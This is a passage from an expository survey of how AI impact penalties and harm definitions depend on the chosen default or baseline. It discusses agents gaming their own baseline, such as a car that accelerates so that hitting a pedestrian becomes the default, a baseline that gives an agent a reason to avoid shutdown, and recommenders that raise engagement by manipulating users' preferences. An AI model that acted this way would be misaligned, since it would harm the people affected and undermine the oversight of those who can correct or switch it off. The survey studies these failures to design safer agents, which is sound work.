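The theft is a case of preemption. If Alice had left the clubs alone, Eve would have taken them, so Bob would have been no better off and the simple formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues get a harm of 1 by excluding the effect of Alice's act on Eve. They hold Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so she steals nothing, and Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them.

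Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation includes a similar step. An act can count as a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while other facts stayed the same. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. An impact penalty that compares only final states would count the bombing as harmless.

Richens and colleagues don't always exclude effects on other people. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. This case has the same causal structure as one in which a thief takes one dollar from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking two. Richens and colleagues think that the first thief harmed Bob but that, in the relevant sense, Alice didn't. They therefore exclude the effect on the second thief but include the effect on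 Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever applies the formula too much freedom to get the answer they want.

In the two cases where Alice keeps the clubs, the utilities are the same, and Bob doesn't have the clubs but would have had them if Alice had acted differently. The cases differ in whether Alice owes him the clubs. Richens and colleagues represent this difference through the default action, and Beckers and colleagues through the default utility. Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default. Both regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about.

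### Custom and obligation

A default can reflect custom instead of duty. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Custom and obligation usually agree, but not always. If the golf shop cheats every customer, Bob would get nothing by custom, so withholding his clubs doesn't count as harm under a descriptive default. It still counts as harm under a normative default, because the shop owes him the clubs.

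Richens and colleagues say that a default action is only a point of comparison, not a claim about what is morally preferable. That is true of their formula, but they chose the defaults for the clerk and the doctor by asking what each ought to have done. In the greenhouse case, a default of leaving the heater off treats the agent like the friend who keeps her own clubs, while a default of turning it on treats the agent like the clerk.

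Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. It will hit the other car in eight seconds, but its rules allow a human driver ten seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence instead, injuring the driver, Bob. Suppose no injury is worth 1, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the injury from a collision 0.

If the default action is to do nothing, the car caused no harm, because Bob would then have been hurt more badly. Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the default is to alert him, the harm is 0.5. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob even if its only options were the fence and the collision. The harm is strict, however, only if the car could also have alerted him. So the manufacturer and Bob can agree on what happened but disagree on what the car should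 have been able to do.

A similar dispute can arise when an AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient's family can compare the result with what a doctor would have done. The hospital can reply that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with results that this policy could have produced. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default.

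### Objections from each side

Beckers and colleagues object to a default action mainly because an agent that takes it can never count as causing harm. If the default is to follow medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them causes zero harm, even when the patient has a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should use no treatment as the default. This works, but it may require one default for judging the drug and another for judging the doctor. An impact penalty usually has only one default, so an agent that follows it gets no penalty whatever happens.

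Richens and colleagues object that a single default utility can't distinguish between two people who contributed to the same outcome. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but wouldn't have dared if he had been holding a golf club. Alice had a club and no duty to give it to him. The default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed, or the robbery wouldn't count as harm. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the club, so by that standard she harmed him too. Default actions can separate the two cases, because Eve should have left Bob alone and Alice was free to keep her club.

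A default utility can also hide a harm that someone else's help offsets. If Alice steals $100 from Bob and Eve gives him $100, he ends up where he started. If the default utility is what he had at the start, Alice counts as having done no harm. One could raise the default utility to count the theft as harm, but it would have to rise with the amount stolen, which is hard to justify.

Finally, the definition considers every available alternative. If the default utility is survival and the strong drug is available, the mild drug counts as harming the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived on the strong one. Richens and colleagues think doctors would call the mild drug less effective for those patients, not harmful.

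### Training an agent against a reference action

More recent work on harm in reinforcement learning also depends on the choice of a reference. The harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) is the share of cases in which an action does worse than the reference. In the paper's opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery does worse than medication in half the cases. Giving everyone surgery and then medication lowers the total to 29 and that share to a quarter.

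The designer can fix the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. With a fixed reference, the method relies on an order of actions from mild to drastic, such as conservative medication, chemotherapy and surgery, and tests whether the more drastic action led to a worse outcome. This test rests on the normative judgement that a drastic action needs more justification than a mild one. A baseline policy could instead represent current practice, which would make the default descriptive.

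The researchers tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They grouped the drug combinations into four possible actions and used one as the fixed reference. The table shows the estimated results, with ranges covering three penalty weights and three assumed correlations between a patient's outcomes under different treatments.

| Policy | Outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
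|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalizes harm | 4.901 to 5.701 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Treatments recorded in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |

The penalty at least halved the harm rate and lowered the outcome by 6% to 19%. Both policies the researchers trained did better than the recorded treatments on both measures.

These figures depend heavily on the model, including the assumed correlation, which the data can't confirm. The researchers also scored the policies with the same kind of harm estimate they used in training. The policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 under all three correlations, which is surprising because the estimate should depend on the correlation.

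The reference in this experiment was itself a treatment. If a patient did badly on the chosen drugs and would have done just as badly on the reference, the method counts no harm, even if a third combination would have worked. A policy that always gave the reference treatment would have a harm rate of 0, however badly its patients did.

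## Proposed ways to choose a default

The reference treatment in the HIV experiment was an easy default to compute, but it hid any harm that it would also have done. Researchers have suggested other defaults for agents that can't safely do nothing. Four tests help to compare them:

- The designer can compute the default in every state the agent might reach.
- The default doesn't depend on the agent's task.
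- It doesn't hide damage that the agent could have avoided.
- The agent can't shift it to its own advantage.

These tests adapt a shorter list from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* and are not a published standard. Victoria Krakovna posted that list on LessWrong as Vika in 2020. She wanted a baseline that penalizes delayed effects, gives the agent no incentive to interfere, and depends only on the previous state.

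One of Vika's examples shows how an agent can shift its own default. An agent is rewarded for driving to the end of a straight road. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed, so if the agent then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. As with the open door, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent only when it accelerates, for setting up the accident. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent has no reason to stop.

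A default that starts before the agent's first action avoids this problem, because nothing the agent does later can change it. But it is harder to compute, since the designer has to simulate everything from the start and know how much time has passed. The first and fourth tests therefore conflict.

The second and third tests conflict when the agent is in the middle of a task. Keeping a moving car on the road requires steering, which is part of the task. If the default leaves out steering, the car crashes, and comparing the agent's actions with a crash hides any lesser damage they cause. The third test can also be applied too strictly. A default that prevents every accident gives the agent a reason to interfere, as it did for the robot whose default was to guard the vase.

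As a compromise, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The finished work then becomes part of the default, so the agent has no reason to undo it. However, the default then depends on the task, and the method works only if rewards are rare. Any damage the agent did before the reward also becomes part of the default.

A reader of the post suggested measuring change from the current state, which the designer always knows. Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, replied that this gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a large change.

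### Defaults that the designer supplies

The most direct proposal is to use a policy that experts know to be safe as the default. For a car, it might be to slow down, pull onto the hard shoulder and stop. The agent then counts as causing whatever would not have happened if the car had pulled over. That includes the spilled coffee, but if the measure counts all changes, it also includes the rest of the journey.

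The default policy must specify an action for every state, including when the car is in a tunnel with no hard shoulder. It can also leave damage unpenalized if the default would have caused the same damage. For example, if an ambulance needs the hard shoulder, a car that blocks it gets no penalty, because the car would also have blocked the ambulance under the default.

Lindner and colleagues recommend testing the choice of baseline in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, the designer of an agent that trades financial assets could run it first on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such tests find faults only in the situations somebody thought to test.

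Another option is a simple rule for the whole domain, such as following the road at a steady speed. It requires much less expertise than a complete safe policy, and it makes the agent responsible for the results of swerving or speeding. But the rule doesn't specify which branch to take at a fork. If the designer adds "take the branch that leads to the destination", the default depends on the task. If the designer adds "keep left", the default depends on an arbitrary choice, as it does for the sorter with two chutes.

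Vika objects more generally to defaults that represent what should happen, because these defaults usually require human input specific to the environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

In a comment on the same post, Turner suggested replacing the no-op in the stepwise baseline with a trained but "dumber" policy. For example, a weakly trained driver would keep the car on the road without driving especially well. The penalty would then apply to differences between the agent's actions and the weak driver's.

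It is hard to decide what to train the weak policy to do, and for how long. In the six-square room, a robot that has fully learned the task walks through the vase, so using its policy as the default makes the penalty for breaking the vase 0 at any weight. If the default is a less trained policy that breaks the vase half the time, the average penalty is half of 5/11, and the weight has to exceed about 6.8 instead of 3.4 to make the detour worthwhile. More training can therefore make the default worse, because the policy learns the side effects along with the task.

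### Defaults taken from people

In the forum discussion about unconscious drivers, one participant preferred to compare what agents do with what people expected them to do, and to count only the departures as the agent's doing. A stranger who steals your wallet would then have a large impact on you, because you expected the stranger to walk past, while a driver who stays in lane would have almost none. This default requires a model of people's expectations.

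People may disagree about what they expected, and even one person may be unsure. The other participant pointed out that someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may still feel that it was predictable. Expectations also adapt, so a family whose robot breaks a glass every week will come to expect broken glass, and the penalty for the next one will fall. An agent could even lower its penalty by announcing the damage in advance. The author meant the proposal to explain what people call impact, and didn't claim that it would make a good penalty.

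Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 baseline hands each decision to a human, so the designer can observe the default by asking someone to take over. The agent is then counted as causing whatever the human would have avoided. The human can follow a winding road or decide whether to answer a letter, and the baseline does not need a no-op action.

If the default is what a human would do in the agent's place, that person has to be available, well informed and fast enough. The agent isn't penalized for repeating the person's ordinary mistakes. The agent can also move into states that a human can't handle. If a car is going so fast that any human driver would crash it, the crash becomes the default. A designer can prevent this by having the human take over earlier, but then has to simulate a longer alternative history.

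Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) use a whole distribution of ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer doesn't calculate an impact penalty. It ranks the possible plans by expected reward and chooses at random from the best fraction $q$, where the sizes of the fractions come from how likely each plan is under ordinary behaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and $q$ is 0.1. The quantilizer picks one of the best 100, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

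$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[c]$$

If one ordinary plan in 1,000 leads to a disaster, the chance of that disaster is at most 1 in 100. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster would be, or to choose a deviation measure.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If a tenth of ordinary plans break a vase, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could break one every time. The guarantee also weakens if the agent chooses each step separately. Three steps at $q = 0.1$ can make a sequence 1,000 times as likely, so a disaster that happens once in 1,000 ordinary sequences could become certain. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a distribution over whole plans.

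A designer could also use ordinary behaviour as the default in an impact penalty, and penalise the agent for doing more damage than people usually do. The agent would then receive only a small penalty for common kinds of carelessness. Records of ordinary behaviour may not exist for a new kind of machine, and if people start to copy the machine, its behaviour becomes part of the record.

### Reference recommenders

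Recommender systems need a default for their effects on people as well as for the content they show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that can raise engagement by changing what users like. Its two baselines are the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender.

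The first reference is the starting-state baseline applied to a person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues call it very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. The second reference is a proxy for an ideal that nobody can measure, in which users see all the content and choose freely among it.

For each item that a user chooses, the method calculates how engaging it would be under three sets of preferences, and adds the results:

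$$\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $u_t^{\pi}$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$ under the recommender $\pi$, $u_0$ for the initial preferences, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the preferences at time $t$ under the random recommender. The engagement $\hat r_t$ increases with how well the item matches the preferences. A recommender that gets clicks only by changing people's tastes scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

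The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each simulated preference was an angle, and most users began near 130°. Users made more predictable choices near 80°, and even more predictable ones near 270°, which gave recommenders an incentive to shift preferences toward those angles. Some recommenders learned to maximize engagement at the next step, and others over the long run. The table shows total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

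| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under the random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its content scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty reversed this and reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommenders' higher sums are unsurprising, since they were trained on that sum. The results show that the method can move a system towards its references, but not that the references are good.

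A company couldn't run this calculation with its users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, using only the data a real site would record, which were the items on offer and the users' choices. They used the model both to train recommenders and to score them. For the long-run recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a sum of 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. For the penalized one, it estimated 15.15, when the true sum was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the more manipulative one.

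The random recommender isn't neutral either. In the simulation, it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Its recommendations also depend on which videos the site has. If half of them are about football, users will see a lot of football.

### When the reference decides what counts as influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence itself by comparison with a default. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, which determines how that person would judge the AI's actions. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

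$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always takes the no-op action. In their first example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them therefore gains from converting him if it has at least three steps.

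To rule this out, Carroll and colleagues propose a test called unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy, judged throughout by someone in the state of mind $\theta$. Converting Bob fails the test because the original Bob objects. The test also blocks many changes that people might welcome. The researchers looked for the best policies that pass the test in five toy examples. In four, the policy they list does nothing beyond the default. In the fifth, the AI makes a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and the researchers find it hard to say whether that is acceptable.

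Whichever policy is chosen as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always passes the test, so the choice matters a great deal. One of the five examples is a news site that can show either news or clickbait, and clickbait leaves readers disillusioned. Neither action amounts to doing nothing. The researchers made news the no-op, reasoning that a site ranking content by upvotes would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the no-op, their definition would count showing news as influence, because it would prevent the disillusionment that clickbait causes.

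The mathematics of an example can't settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that nudges Diana, who is tired, to exercise, which she resents until she has more energy. The states, actions and rewards are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues still find a no-op useful for theoretical analysis, and suggest that designers be especially careful about influence where the no-op is hard to define.

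### A delivery drone that can't hover

The proposals can lead to very different judgments of the same event. Suppose a remote pilot hands a delivery drone over to an agent in mid-flight. The drone has fixed wings and no hover command, so it has to keep moving to stay in the air. The shortest route to the customer passes low over a horse paddock. The agent takes it, and the horses bolt and break a fence. Going around the paddock would have taken an extra minute.

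The penalty is the chance that the fence would have stayed intact if the default had started just before the drone reached the paddock. Suppose the extra minute loses the agent 3 points of reward and the penalty weight is 5. The agent then goes around only if the penalty is above 0.6. This case and its numbers are invented, and the conclusions are inferences from the definitions above.

| Default | What the drone does under it | Penalty for the fence | Agent's choice |
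|---|---|---|---|
| Motors off | Comes down among the horses | 0 | Flies over |
| Expert policy | Climbs and circles above an empty field | 1 | Goes round |
| Domain rule | Holds its course and height, over the paddock | 0 | Flies over |
| Weak trained policy | Crosses the paddock 3 times in 10 | 0.7 | Goes round |
| What the horses' owner expects | Keeps away | 1 | Goes round |
| What the customer expects | Takes the shortest route | 0 | Flies over |
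| Remote pilot decides | Crosses the paddock 1 time in 10 | 0.9 | Goes round |
| Ordinary past flights | Cross the paddock half the time | 0.5 | Flies over |

The only reason the domain rule gives no penalty is that the agent has already turned towards the paddock. Ten seconds earlier, holding course would have taken the drone past the horses. With rollouts, the agent would get the penalty when it turned, but it would then have no reason to turn away, like the driver approaching the red light.

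The expert policy is the default that leads to the clearest judgment here, as long as the experts knew about an empty field nearby. Using the remote pilot as the default is almost as clear, but it requires another default for the time before the pilot reacts. If the pilot needs two seconds to react and the drone needs ten control decisions a second, somebody still has to specify the first 20 decisions.

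### Using several defaults at once

With so much disagreement, a designer might prefer not to rely on one default. Carroll and colleagues took this approach in 2022 when they gave their two references equal weight, which they describe as hedging their bets. For defaults that lead to the states $s'_1, s'_2, \dots$, the designer could charge the agent by the average deviation or by the largest:

$$d_{\text{average}} = \sum_i w_i\, d(s; s'_i) \qquad d_{\text{worst}} = \max_i\, d(s; s'_i)$$

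The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The following comparison of these two rules is again an inference from the formulas, not a published result.

Measured against the drone's expert policy, domain rule and ordinary flights, the penalties for the fence are 1, 0 and 0.5. If the agent uses their equally weighted average, 0.5, it flies over the paddock. If it uses the largest, 1, it goes round. A default that hides damage lowers the average penalty for it, and adding "motors off" to the list would lower the average further, to 0.375. The largest penalty would still be 1, because one good default is enough to expose the damage.

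Using the largest penalty instead of the average also makes the penalty harder to manipulate. Before the drone turns towards the paddock, the domain rule would give a penalty of 1 for the fence, so the average is about 0.83 and crossing isn't worthwhile. After the turn, the average falls to 0.5 and crossing becomes worthwhile. Unless the designer also penalizes the turn, the agent can lower the average penalty for the damage by turning the drone towards the paddock first. The largest penalty stays at 1 throughout, because the turn doesn't change what the expert policy would do.

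But using the largest penalty also judges the agent against the most demanding default on the list. Suppose a loose dog is about to frighten the horses. Under each of the three defaults above, the fence would break. A remote pilot would have dived to chase the dog away one time in five. If the designer adds the pilot to the list, an agent that flies on gets an average penalty of 0.05 and a largest penalty of 0.2. Either penalty gives the agent a reason to dive at a stranger's dog, but the incentive is four times as strong with the largest penalty. Averaging weakens the incentive to interfere without removing it, and in the sushi restaurant, where both routes were equally long, even a weak incentive was enough to determine which one the agent took.

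Using the largest penalty across the defaults may also leave the agent with no action that avoids a penalty. If the sorter's two defaults are "left" and "right", the average penalty is 0.5 in each direction, the same as for a coin toss, and the largest is 1. Neither rule helps the machine choose, and using the largest doubles the penalty for working at all. If the designer responds by lowering the penalty's weight, that also weakens the penalty for damage that every default would have avoided.

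Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent treat a high penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, instead of just avoiding the action. An agent could also ask when different defaults give very different penalties. If a vase would have stayed whole under every default on the list, the agent needs no advice about breaking it. For the paddock, the penalties range from 0 to 1, so the agent should ask somebody, preferably before take-off, because it can't stop in the air to wait for an answer.
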